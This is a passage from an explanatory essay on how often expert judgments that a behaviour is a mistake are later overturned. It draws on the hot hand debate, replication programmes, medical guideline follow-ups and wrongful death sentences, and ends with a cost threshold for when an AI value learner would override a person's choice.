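Miller and Sanjurjo replied that bets are a poor guide to how likely people think something is. Someone who bets on a hit whenever they think the chance is above 50% could switch from "miss" to "hit" because of a tiny change in belief. Simonsohn answered that people don't usually bet that way, and that the pattern was just as strong for players whose hit rate was far from 50%. Miller and Sanjurjo also pooled the bets and found that players scored about 7 percentage points more often on shots that someone had predicted would go in.

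If the two claims are judged separately, the label "any belief in the hot hand is an illusion" is overturned. The label "people see stronger streaks than there are" is unresolved, although Simonsohn's evidence makes it more likely right than wrong. Ritzwoller and Romano quote the economist Daniel Benjamin, who wrote that the correction "re-opens–but does not answer" that second question.

Miller and Sanjurjo add that the original researchers, and many who followed them, had long meant the stronger claim that people see a hot hand that isn't there. A value learner trained on 2010 textbooks would have learned that claim and classified a coach's wish to have the ball passed to the hot player as a mistake. It would have counted the coach's objections as further evidence of the illusion.

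### Two ways to be wrong about irrationality

A psychologist who calls a behaviour irrational relies on an observation of what people do and a standard for what they should do, and either can be wrong. People may not behave as the first study reported, in which case nobody is making the alleged mistake. Or they may behave as reported, but the standard was wrong and the behaviour was reasonable.

The hot hand label was overturned in the second way. Players do believe in streaks, but the researchers had compared that belief with a faulty measurement of the streaks themselves, so repeating the surveys and shooting tests with more people would not have exposed the problem.

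A label can also change because researchers reinterpret the behaviour, as has happened with *overinference*, or reading too much into new evidence. Overinference looks much like ignoring base rates. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease, and a positive test result is four times as likely if the patient has it. The prior odds are 1 to 4, so a positive result makes them even, and the right answer is 50%. A doctor who says 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, might have ignored the base rate and started from even odds. Or the doctor might have started from the correct odds of 1 to 4 but treated a positive result as 16 times as likely if the patient has the disease, instead of four times.

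One such answer can't show which error the doctor made. To find out, researchers have to vary the base rate and the strength of the evidence separately, and use a model that allows for both errors. When *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) allows for a wider set of biases, the evidence for overinference disappears, and neglect of base rates is the only distortion left in the overall results. The people in the data made errors under either model, but a machine that corrected them for overinference might tell them to give less weight to new evidence when they needed to give more weight to base rates.

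### What the replication programmes measured

Since the early 2010s, researchers have repeated hundreds of published studies in psychology, economics and related fields to see whether the results hold up. The broadest results so far appeared in April 2026. They come from SCORE, a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency programme that involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

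*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. A replication succeeded if it gave a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49% of the papers and 55% of the individual claims replicated. For about 10% of the papers, the replication gave a significant result with a different pattern, and for 40% it showed no clear effect. About half of the studies in earlier programmes also replicated.

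The median effect size, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Small samples probably do not explain most of the failures, because the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But original estimates tend to be too large, since journals prefer significant results and the programme chose only positive findings to repeat. Some replications may therefore have missed a real effect that was smaller than first reported.

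As with medical reversals, the rate depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest figure comes from pooling the original data with the new data, which favours the original result. The lowest comes from checking whether the original effect lies within the replication's margin of error. Even a real effect fails this test if the first estimate was badly inflated.

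SCORE did better than the medical studies on selection. It drew its papers at random from the chosen journals, so doubt about a claim had much less influence on whether anyone tested it. Cost and convenience still affected which papers were tested. Of 1,500 papers eligible for replication, teams started work on 198 and finished 164. Nobody knows whether cheap studies are more or less reliable than expensive ones.

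These results don't show that half of all labels of irrationality are wrong. Most of the claims were probably not about mistakes, since the programme included any positive statistical finding about people, from business research to sociology. Many were each based on a single paper, whereas a label has to be widely shared to count, and a bias that reaches the textbooks has usually been supported by more than one study.

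Even in studies of bias, a replication doesn't test the standard used to call a behaviour a mistake. If a replication found that thinking of a high number didn't make people pay more for chocolate, it would still be a mistake to let the number affect the price. A successful replication doesn't show that the standard was right either. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication can share the same design flaw, as the hot hand studies did for decades.

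Suppose that psychologists have reported 100 biases, that half of them replicate, and that the standard of rationality is wrong in one case in five, whether or not the behaviour replicates. Of the 50 that replicate, 10 rest on a wrong standard, which leaves 40 that describe something people really do and that really is a mistake. The combined failure rate is therefore 60%. A machine deciding which of someone's choices to treat as errors needs this combined rate, but replication programmes measure only the 50% of reports that fail to replicate.

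## Judgments followed forward from a fixed starting list

Researchers mostly test an established treatment after someone has doubted it, so the failure rate in those tests is a poor guide to treatments that nobody doubts. A better design starts with a fixed list of judgments and follows every one, whether or not anyone questioned it. No one seems to have done this for judgments that a behaviour was a mistake. Medical researchers have done it for published conclusions, famous studies and official advice to doctors, and a team of lawyers and statisticians has done it for death sentences.

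### Conclusions about liver disease

Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, followed 474 conclusions from articles on cirrhosis and hepatitis published between 1945 and 1999. They picked many of the articles by taking the first one in each five-year period, then the last, then the second and so on, which left little room to favour memorable ones. They copied the main conclusion from each abstract and modernised outdated terms. Six liver specialists, who didn't know each article's publication date, authors or type of study, then judged whether its conclusion was still true, obsolete but not false, or false.

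In 2000 the specialists considered 60% of the conclusions true, 19% obsolete and 21% false. The *half-life*, the time it takes for half the conclusions to become false or obsolete, was 45 years. The Rheumatologist's *Scientometrics & the Study of Being Wrong* reports that Hall and Platell had estimated the same half-life for surgical research in 1997. The match may be a coincidence, because they also estimated that 0.75% of the truths were lost each year, and at that rate it would take at least 67 years to lose half.

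The half-life is a poor measure of how often conclusions are overturned, because it counts obsolete conclusions as failures. A finding that a drug works better than no treatment is still true after a better drug arrives. Of the conclusions that were not obsolete, about 26% were false.

Poynard, Thabut and colleagues updated the verdicts in 2009 and reported the results in *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (2010). Five specialists, two of them new, reviewed the earlier verdicts and changed a verdict only if at least three agreed. They changed five out of 474, reclassifying three true conclusions as false or obsolete and two others as true. This suggests that the verdicts were stable, but people probably depart less from earlier answers when asked to amend them than when they start from a blank form.

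### How a survival curve deals with unfinished cases

Many of the 474 conclusions were recent, so they had had little time to fail. Medical statisticians handle this problem, called *censoring*, with a *survival curve*, which estimates the share of cases that last at least a given number of years. They usually draw the curve using the *Kaplan–Meier method*.

Suppose a researcher takes ten judgments from old advice manuals, each calling some behaviour a mistake. Five come from 1970, two from 1990 and three from 2005. By 2020, three of the 1970 judgments have been overturned, in 1980, 1990 and 2010, and the other seven still stand. A simple count gives an overturn rate of 30%.

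That count treats a label from 2005 as if it had already survived as many years of scrutiny as a label from 1970 has faced. The Kaplan–Meier method uses each label only for the years in which the researcher could observe it. Each time a label is overturned, she takes all the labels that had lasted that long and were still under observation, and calculates the share that survived. Then she multiplies these shares together.

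| Age at which a label fell | Labels under observation at that age | Share that got through | Survival so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 20 years | 6 | 5/6 | 75% |
| 40 years | 3 | 2/3 | 50% |

One of the ten labels was overturned at age 10. The three from 2005 were only 15 years old in 2020, so six labels could be followed to age 20, when another was overturned. The two from 1990 had not reached age 40 by 2020, which left three, and one of those was overturned at that age. The researcher would estimate that half of such labels are overturned within 40 years, although she has seen only 30% of them overturned.

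The estimate is shaky because its last step depends on three labels. If the label overturned in 2010 had held, survival would have stayed at 75%. The method also assumes that labels that dropped out would have been overturned at the same rate as those that stayed. This is reasonable for the labels from 2005, which dropped out only because follow-up ended in 2020. It would be much less so if people had stopped studying some labels because those labels were obviously right, or because the people they condemned had no one to defend them.

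The researcher also needs to know when each label was overturned. Suppose she knew only that three of the 1970 labels had been overturned by 2020, and recorded 2020 as the date for all three. Each would seem to have lasted 50 years. The survival curve would stay at 100% until then and drop to 40%, because three of the five labels of that age would be overturned at once. It would overstate survival in the early years and understate it at the end.

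The 2002 liver study had this flaw because it counted every failed conclusion as lasting until 2000, however long ago it had failed. Survival at 50 years was 26%, according to Clough in *Keeping up with medical 'truth'*. After a critique, Poynard and colleagues estimated when each of these conclusions had failed, and the new analysis put survival at 85% at 20 years, 52% at 40 years and a little under half at 50.

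### Famous studies and the ones nobody repeated

*Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) is the follow-up study that Ruhmkorff held up as a model for historians of science. Ioannidis took all 49 studies of a treatment or preventive measure that had appeared in leading journals between 1990 and 2003 and been cited more than 1,000 times. Of these, 45 reported that the treatment worked. He then looked for later studies that were better controlled or of similar or larger size.

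Later research contradicted 7 of the 45 claims (16%). For another 7, the benefit turned out to be much smaller, briefer or more limited than the first study had suggested. Later research confirmed 20 claims (44%), and 11 (24%) remained largely unchallenged.

One of the contradicted studies followed 48,470 women and found 44% less coronary heart disease among those who took hormones after the menopause. A doctor who believed this finding could have told a woman who refused hormones that she was making a mistake. A trial of 16,608 women later found that a combination of two hormones raised the risk of the disease by 29%.

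Leaving out the 11 unchallenged claims raises the share contradicted from 16% to 21%, or 7 out of 34. If all 11 were false, the share would be 40%, or 18 out of 45. They are probably not all false, because researchers sometimes leave a claim alone when the first result is so convincing that repeating the study would be unethical. The 11 include the finding that folic acid in pregnancy prevents certain birth defects. But some may have been unchallenged only because they were new. Among the randomized trials, 8 of the 23 from 1990 to 1995 had been contradicted or weakened by 2004, compared with 1 of the 16 later ones.

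The 45 claims are also not independent. The 7 contradicted claims concern only four treatments, since three were about vitamin E and two about hormones. Six of the 20 confirmed claims were about lowering cholesterol.

Many claims in famous studies seem to go unchallenged. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, which covers the years after Ioannidis's study, found 89 highly cited studies, of which only 24 had a replication that met the paper's criteria.

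In *Evidence reversals in primary care research* (2021), Ruchon, Grad and colleagues followed less famous trials for longer. They took 408 randomized trials that a service for family doctors had summarised between 2002 and 2005. The service's editors scan 102 journals each month and pick studies that are well designed and measure something patients care about. Pairs of raters compared each result with the entry on the same subject in a medical reference work in 2019. They judged that 35 results (9%) had been reversed, 359 had not, and 14 were unclear.

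About half of the reversals went from "this works" to "this doesn't", and the rest went the other way. For example, a 2003 trial found that a steroid made no important difference to how soon children with sore throats felt relief, but by 2009 a review of eight trials had found that steroids brought relief about six hours sooner. Likewise, people can be wrong when they dismiss a remedy as useless or when they call refusing it a mistake.

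The 9% probably understates the error rate, because Ruchon and colleagues counted a trial as "not reversed" if nobody had produced new evidence on the subject. They did not record how many trials this applied to. If there was new evidence for half of the 408 trials, the reversal rate among those would be 17%, and if there was new evidence for a quarter, it would be 34%.

Some reversals don't mean the original judgment was wrong. Doctors long recommended aspirin to people without heart disease to prevent a first heart attack. That advice may have been right when doctors first gave it, but smoking has since declined and heart disease has become less common, so aspirin now prevents fewer heart attacks and the bleeding it causes matters more. This is another reason to count each claim separately for each society and period.

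### Strong advice about the heart

The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association publish joint guidelines for doctors. A Class I recommendation, their strongest kind, means that doctors should use the treatment or procedure. In *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations*, Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) listed all 619 Class I recommendations in 11 guidelines from 1998 to 2007 and looked for each one in the next edition.

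According to a summary by the American College of Cardiology (2014), the committees kept 495 recommendations (80%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%) and omitted 67 (10.8%). The share they kept ranged from 15% in one guideline to 94% in another, so the overall share is a poor estimate for any single guideline.

Omitted recommendations count as unresolved because a committee might drop one that was wrong, that had become too obvious to mention or that a newer treatment had replaced. The 9.2% covers both recommendations that a committee reversed and those it only softened, for example from "should" to "may", so at most 9.2% were reversed.

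The next table compares the four lists. The liver figures are from the 2009 update. For the highly cited studies, a claim counts as having held up even if its benefit later proved smaller.

| Starting list | Overturned | Unresolved | Overturned share of all | Share of settled cases | Share if every unresolved case is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 474 conclusions on liver disease | 100 | 90 | 21% | 26% | 40% |
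| 45 highly cited claims that a treatment works | 7 | 11 | 16% | 21% | 40% |
| 619 cardiology recommendations | 57 | 67 | 9% | 10% | 20% |
| 408 trials for family doctors | 35 | 14 | 9% | 9% | 12% |

The liver conclusions had by far the longest time in which they could be overturned, at 10 to 64 years, while the cardiology recommendations were followed through only one revision. The rates for established treatments tested in new trials ranged from 13% to 40%, mostly higher than those in the fourth column. This would be expected if doubts about the treatments prompted many of the trials, but the lists differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence for that explanation.

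### Whether better evidence makes a judgment last

Two of these studies seem to disagree about whether well-supported judgments last longer. In the cardiology guidelines, committees kept 90.5% of recommendations based on several randomized trials, 81% of those based on one trial or on non-randomized studies, and 73.7% of those based on opinion. In the 2002 liver study, conclusions from meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies, had a 20-year survival of 57%, compared with 85% for those from randomized trials and 87% for those from non-randomized studies.

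The liver result would be odd if true, and Poynard and colleagues had expected the opposite. Meta-analyses deal with treatments, while many of the other studies described a disease or assessed a diagnostic test. This difference could explain the result if descriptions lasted longer, but the data don't support that. In the later analysis, 50% of the conclusions about treatment survived for 50 years, compared with 18% of those about diagnosis and 40% of the rest.

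The way the 2002 study dated failures could have produced the gap on its own. All 84 meta-analyses appeared after 1979, so any that had failed by 2000 were recorded as failing within about 20 years. Of the 220 non-randomized studies, 140 appeared before 1980. Even if one of those had failed after five years, the 2002 study would have recorded it as lasting more than 20. Ioannidis suggests another possibility, that large trials often refute meta-analyses of small ones. This may well have happened to some of the liver conclusions.

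When Poynard and colleagues estimated the real dates of failure, the gap disappeared. Survival at 25 years was 87% for meta-analyses, 92% for randomized trials and 87% for non-randomized studies, and the differences could easily be due to chance. But these figures are inconsistent with the same article's figure of 85% for the whole list at 20 years, since survival can't rise with time. They remove the evidence that meta-analyses did worse, but don't establish that all three kinds of study did equally well.

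The results still disagree mildly, because better evidence was a clear advantage in the guidelines but not in the liver study. Much of this difference may come from who decided whether a judgment had lasted. The liver specialists assessed each conclusion without knowing what kind of study it came from, while the guideline committees knew how strong the evidence was and followed rules that gave most weight to several randomized trials. According to the American College of Cardiology summary, a recommendation based on several such trials is unlikely to change unless several new trials contradict it, whereas one based on opinion can change when opinion does.

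Penn Today, the news site of Neuman's university, reports further analysis that supports this explanation, suggesting that committees seldom downgraded a recommendation because of new research. Many downgrades may have come from experts reading the existing research differently. If so, the gap between 90.5% and 73.7% partly measures how freely committees changed their minds. Hospitals and insurers also build guidelines into their quality measures, so a recommendation could stay in place for the same reasons as an outdated diagnosis in a psychiatric manual.

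The American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014) notes that the level of evidence was available for only 448 of the 619 recommendations. After Neuman and colleagues allowed for differences between guidelines, the odds of being downgraded, reversed or omitted were 3.1 times as high for recommendations based on opinion as for those based on several trials, and 3.5 times as high for those based on one trial or non-randomized studies. So recommendations with weak evidence lasted no better than those based on opinion. Even among recommendations based on several trials, committees downgraded or reversed 3.8% and omitted another 5.7%, according to NEJM's *Poor Retention of Guideline Recommendations* (2014).

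Randomized trials also did better in Ioannidis's results. Later research contradicted or weakened 5 of the 6 highly cited non-randomized studies, but only 9 of the 39 randomized trials. Six is a tiny number, and he thought researchers might be especially keen to check famous non-randomized studies. I think randomized trials probably produce more reliable conclusions, but none of these lists shows by how much.

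### Death sentences and the search for errors

Wrongful convictions are the best-studied example of errors that go unnoticed because people stop looking. In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (2014), Gross, O'Brien and colleagues followed all 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004. By the end of 2004, 117 of them (1.6%) had been exonerated, meaning that officials had decided they were no longer legally guilty of the crime.

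The 1.6% leaves out errors that had not yet come to light. Exonerations in death penalty cases took about ten years on average, and many of the prisoners had arrived only a year or two before the count. More importantly, 36% of the prisoners had left death row because a court or governor changed their sentence, usually to life in prison. Someone who faces execution nearly always has a lawyer, and judges take claims of innocence seriously. Most of that effort stops once the threat of execution is gone. Prisoners who had left death row were exonerated at about one eighth the rate of those still there.

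Gross and colleagues therefore drew a survival curve. An exoneration corresponds to a label being overturned, and a prisoner who leaves death row in any other way drops out of observation, like the labels from 2005 in the invented example. From the curve, they estimated that 4.1% of prisoners would have been exonerated within 21.4 years of conviction if all had stayed under threat of execution (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%).

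The method assumes that the prisoners who dropped out would have been exonerated at the same rate as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues doubted this for two groups. Innocence was probably rarer among the executed prisoners, because officials and lawyers check a case more carefully as the execution date approaches. It was probably more common among the prisoners who received a lesser sentence, because a judge who doubts a verdict may prefer not to let the execution go ahead.

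The two biases pull in opposite directions, and the team calculated how they might balance. By 21.4 years, an estimated 2.2% of prisoners would be exonerated while under threat of execution, 23.8% would be executed and 48.3% would receive a lesser sentence. Suppose that none of the executed prisoners would ever have been exonerated, and that those with lesser sentences would have been exonerated at *m* times the 2.2% rate if they had stayed on death row. The total is then

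2.2% + *m* × 2.2% × 48.3%.

If *m* is 1.77, this comes to 4.1%, the same as the estimate from the survival curve. Gross and colleagues thought that 2 was a reasonable value, which would make 4.1% slightly too low. But *m* is a guess, and if prisoners with lesser sentences were no more likely than average to be innocent, it would be 1 and the total about 3.3%.

Some exonerated prisoners may be guilty. Gross and colleagues thought such mistakes were rare, because it is so hard to persuade American courts to reopen a case, and they knew of only one. They calculated that the rate of false convictions would be 3.7% if 10% of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, and 3.3% if 20% were. The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that every innocent person who spent 21.4 years on death row was cleared. Some of the 216 prisoners who stayed longer than that may be innocent. A reviewer of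 the paper proposed a different model, in which only some prisoners ever get a serious campaign on their behalf. Gross and colleagues agreed that this would be a valuable check, but it needs more complete data.

Some judges have believed the error rate is far lower. In 2006 US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia put it at 0.027% for American criminal convictions. The figure comes from dividing the known exonerations, nearly all of them for murder or rape, by all convictions for serious crimes, including burglary and tax evasion. About 95% of those convictions follow a guilty plea, and hardly anyone re-examines them. The calculation therefore counts every conviction that nobody re-examined as correct.

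### How hard anyone looks

If the 4.1% estimate is right, the 117 exonerations by 2004 were only about two fifths of the number that continued scrutiny would have produced. The same reasoning applies to judgments that a behaviour was a mistake. The share overturned is roughly the share that are wrong multiplied by the chance that an error is discovered.

Suppose that 20% of a society's labels about diet and 20% of its labels about sexual behaviour are wrong. Nutritionists re-examine diets constantly and find 90% of the errors, so 18% of the labels about diet are overturned. Hardly anyone is willing to study sexual behaviour, so only 10% of those errors are found and 2% of the labels are overturned. A value learner that relied on the rates at which labels are overturned would estimate that a label about diet is nine times as likely to be wrong as a label about sexual behaviour, when the two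 are equally likely to be wrong.

Most psychiatrists ignored Hooker's study of homosexual men until protests started a serious debate. When the people a label condemns are poor, frightened or in prison, a false label can last for a long time without any sign that it is false.

Death sentences are especially useful as a record of errors because every prisoner on death row gets extra scrutiny from the start, whether or not anyone doubts the verdict. A researcher could get a similar advantage by studying other judgments that are reviewed on a schedule, such as medical guidelines, though the effort put into each review varies.

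*Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* describes an unusually thorough study. The researchers took a random sample of 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines and went through 39,136 references published in the four or five years since. Of the 113 recommendations, 25 (22%) might have needed updating. An update is not always a reversal, so 22% is an upper limit on the share that were wrong.

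During the COVID-19 pandemic, some committees kept their guidelines under constant review. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* followed 1,182 recommendations from 26 such guidelines and found a median survival of 739 days, or about two years. This must be shorter than the 45 years in the liver study partly because doctors knew very little about COVID-19 at first and learned quickly. The frequency of review also matters, because a committee that meets every few years could not have recorded a lifespan of two years, however fast the evidence changed.

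An observed overturn rate can be too high as well as too low. If the people who re-examine a label strongly want it overturned, they may overturn some labels that were right, just as some exonerated prisoners may be guilty. Tobacco companies, for example, had a strong motive to look for flaws in the case against smoking. For most labels, though, too little scrutiny is probably the bigger problem.

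### From clinics and courts to everyday behaviour

Most of the claims in the four medical lists are about what doctors should do, and few are about how people live. They are also unusually easy to check, because each has a date and an author, and someone can usually run a trial. The cardiology recommendations that rested on opinion are probably closer to ordinary mistake labels, since few such labels have ever rested on a randomized trial. Committees dropped or weakened about 26% of those recommendations at the next revision, though often for reasons that had little to do with new evidence.

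*Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* comes closer to everyday behaviour. It examined studies that linked a disease to a risk factor. Newspapers preferred those about lifestyle, which readers can change. Later meta-analyses confirmed 48.7% of the studies that newspapers had covered. The figure was 34% for the first study on a question and 56.3% for later studies. A reader who gave up a food after the first news report would have been acting on a claim that later research usually failed to confirm, though a single news story doesn't amount to a shared judgment.

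The liver study also found that negative conclusions, such as "this treatment makes no difference", lasted much better than positive ones. After 50 years, 72% of the negative conclusions survived, compared with 40% of the positive ones. Most mistake labels are positive claims that a habit causes harm, so their survival may be closer to that of the positive conclusions. But part of the difference arose because the specialists rated 25% of the positive conclusions obsolete and only 2% of the negative ones. That part does not apply to labels, because a warning does not become obsolete in the way that a drug does.

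Criminal verdicts resemble mistake labels in that they condemn someone, and a false one can ruin a life. But a court decides whether a person did a particular act, not whether the act was wrong. In 1950 an American court could convict a man of having sex with another man and be right about what he had done. Neither DNA testing nor legal review would have exonerated him, because the error was in the law. Gross and colleagues also warned against applying their 4.1% even to other crimes.

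## From a historical rate to a rule for deference

Published error rates range from under 5% for alleged false alarms to 40% for some medical practices tested in a new trial, and a value learner could not safely use any of them directly. It would have to adjust the rate for the judges' errors and for labels that are not independent, choose which past labels to compare a new one with, and weigh the downsides of acting. An invented register illustrates the arithmetic. It lists 100 mistake labels, ten for each of ten behaviours, and adjudicators today judge 20 of the labels to be wrong.

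### Correcting for the adjudicators' errors

Adjudicators can miss a wrong label, and they can condemn a right one. Their *sensitivity* is the share of wrong labels that they correctly judge wrong, and their *specificity* is the share of right labels that they correctly clear. So the labels they judge wrong are a mixture:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

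Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the adjudicators judge 20 of 100 labels wrong, and that they catch 80% of wrong labels and clear 90% of right ones. The corrected rate is then (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or about 14%. Of the 20 labels they judged wrong, about 11 really are wrong and 9 are right. They also missed about 3 wrong ones. If they clear only 80% of right labels, the corrected rate is 0%, because they would judge 20 labels wrong even if all 100 were right.

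The correction can be imprecise even in medicine, where error rates are easier to measure. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anything from zero to almost 10%. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's specificity, which another team had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

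Specificity matters most when wrong labels are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example from online moderation. If one item in a thousand breaks the rules, and the program checking them flags one permitted item in a thousand, about half of the items it flags are permitted. If only 5 of the 100 labels were wrong, adjudicators with the error rates above would reject about 4 of the wrong labels and 9 or 10 of the correct ones.

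Error rates measured on one kind of label may also not apply to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem in AI systems that mark other models' answers. The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how well a judge tells right from wrong, with 0 meaning no better than chance. On biology questions, one AI judge scored 0.38 when marking one model's answers and 0.09 when marking another's. Fiedler found a case where using the same error rates for both models made the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence.

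The same thing could happen with labels about diet and sexual behaviour. Suppose 20% of the diet labels are wrong, and adjudicators catch 80% of those and uphold 90% of the rest. They will judge 24% of the diet labels wrong, and the formula will correctly return 20%. Suppose also that 30% of the labels about sexual behaviour are wrong, but the adjudicators share the old prejudices, so they catch only 40% of those and uphold 95% of the rest. They will judge 15.5% wrong, and correcting that figure with the error rates for diet gives 8%. The labels about sexual behaviour then look much more reliable than the diet labels, though they are actually less reliable, and the correction has made this false difference larger.

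To measure the error rates, a researcher could mix in some labels that other evidence has already shown to be true or false. But those tend to be easy ones, like the claim that cigarettes cause lung cancer, and adjudicators will probably do worse on the rest. Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible values when there are no good measurements. If sensitivity is between 70% and 90% and specificity is between 80% and 95%, an observed rate of 20% implies a true rate between 0% and 23%.

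### Labels that stand or fall together

The ten claims about each behaviour are not independent, because writers copied from one another and someone who disliked a habit might blame it for several diseases at once. Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as

1 + ρ × (*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would carry the same information. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 100 labels carry the information of about 18.

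The estimate is still 14%, but it is much less certain. Treating the 100 labels as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 25%. With 18 independent labels, the interval is roughly 0% to 40%, even if we know the adjudicators' error rates exactly.

Adding more claims about the same ten behaviours would hardly help. Even 1,000 claims, 100 about each behaviour, would be worth only about 20 independent labels. Labelling one claim about each of 100 unrelated behaviours would give 100. The correlation of 0.5 is a guess, and it is high compared with education research, where most correlations are below 0.2. At 0.2, a register with 10 claims about each of the ten behaviours would be worth about 36 labels.

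*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles both problems together. It used an AI judge to measure how often reviewers of the same scientific paper make similar points. In each of 10,000 rounds, it drew whole papers at random, varied the judge's error rates, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. The spread of the results therefore reflects both sources of uncertainty. Someone working with the register would draw whole behaviours in the same way.

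Adjudicators' errors are correlated too, so a large panel may be little more informative than a small one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges carried the information of 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen with independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges carried the information of 3.51 independent ones, and two judges that differed only in their random training seed made strongly correlated errors.

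The design effect also applies to the people who share a label. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, a thousand neighbours who agree provide about as much evidence as five independent ones, and a million provide hardly any more. A value learner that treats each person's judgment as independent will therefore be far too confident. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports a similar weakness in programs that learn from human ratings how to combine the scores of several AI judges. The programs worked fairly well when 30% of the ratings were random noise, but performed poorly when some raters consistently scored too high or too low.

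### Choosing which past labels to compare

A *reference class* is the group of past cases that someone uses to estimate the chances in a new one. A narrow class resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer cases. Manski and Sheshinski describe this trade-off in medicine in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2023). A widely used American tool estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer from eight attributes, including her age and how many close relatives have had the disease. The tool puts all white women in one group, although doctors think Ashkenazi Jewish women are considerably more likely than other white women to carry a dangerous mutation.

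For mistake labels, an obvious way to divide the register is by the quality of the original evidence, as long as coders assess it without using the outcome. Suppose that for five of the ten behaviours, someone had compared people who behaved that way with people who didn't, and that nobody had done so for the other five, which include retiring early.

| Reference class | Labels | Worth in independent labels | Judged wrong | Corrected rate | Partly pooled rate |
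|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole register | 100 | 18 | 20 | 14% | 14% |
| Comparison made | 50 | 9 | 5 | 0% | 7% |
| No comparison | 50 | 9 | 15 | 29% | 21% |
| Early retirement only | 10 | 1.8 | 6 | 71% | 24% |

The pooled rate of 14% combines well-supported and poorly supported labels, whose rates differ greatly. But the corrected rates for the separate groups are too extreme to believe. They imply that well-supported labels are never wrong and that 71% of claims about early retirement are wrong. The evidence for this is equivalent to less than two independent labels, and even two could only give a raw rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, whatever the true rate is.

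*Partial pooling* moves each group's rate towards the overall average, and moves the rates of small groups furthest. In the table, the adjusted rate for a group equivalent to *n* independent labels gives a weight of *n* ÷ (*n* + 9) to the group's own rate and the remaining weight to the average. The group's own rate gets a weight of one half in each half of the register, but only one sixth for early retirement, which lowers that group's rate from 71% to 24%.

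The 9 in that formula is an assumption about how similar the groups are. If their true rates differ widely, the average is a poor guide to any one of them, and the 9 should be replaced with a smaller number. Using 3 would make the rate for early retirement 36%. Keeping the 9 but moving the rate towards the 21% for poorly supported labels, rather than the overall 14%, would give about 30%. Statisticians can estimate the right number from the spread of rates when there are many groups, but a register of ten behaviours is too small for that.

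### When to override and when to warn

Let *q* be the chance that a label is wrong about the person in front of the machine. Let *C*1 be the cost of leaving a real mistake alone, and *C*2 the cost of overriding a sound choice. Leaving the person alone has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *C*1, and overriding has an expected cost of *q* × *C*2. Overriding is cheaper only if

*q* < *C*1 ÷ (*C*1 + *C*2).

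Medical researchers proposed a threshold like this almost 50 years ago for deciding when to treat a patient who may not be ill, but it is not widely used outside teaching. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which the benefit of intervening when a patient has cancer is 16 times the harm of intervening when the patient does not, so doctors should intervene once the risk of cancer passes about 6%.

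Often nobody can put numbers on how bad each kind of error would be. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, therefore start from the probability and work out how much worse one error would have to be than the other. If a patient has a 20% chance of being ill, treatment makes sense only if failing to treat a sick patient is at least four times as bad as treating a healthy one. A doctor may be able to judge whether it is without putting a number on either error.

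Suppose a woman of 58 asks the AI system that manages her pension to start paying it, so that she can stop work. Most people around her think retiring so early is a mistake. Manski and Sheshinski use pension ages as an example of the same dilemma, because a minimum age stops some people from retiring shortsightedly but hurts others who have good reasons to retire early, such as poor health.

The register gives a 24% chance that the general claim against early retirement is wrong. Even if the claim is right about most people, early retirement may still suit her. If it suits one person in ten in that case, the chance that the "mistake" label is wrong about her is 24% plus a tenth of the remaining 76%, or about 32%.

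Suppose a mistaken retirement would lower her wellbeing by 20 units, and keeping her at work when she was right to stop would lower it by 80, because she can't get those years back. The threshold is 20 ÷ (20 + 80), or 20%. Since 32% is higher, the system should not override her.

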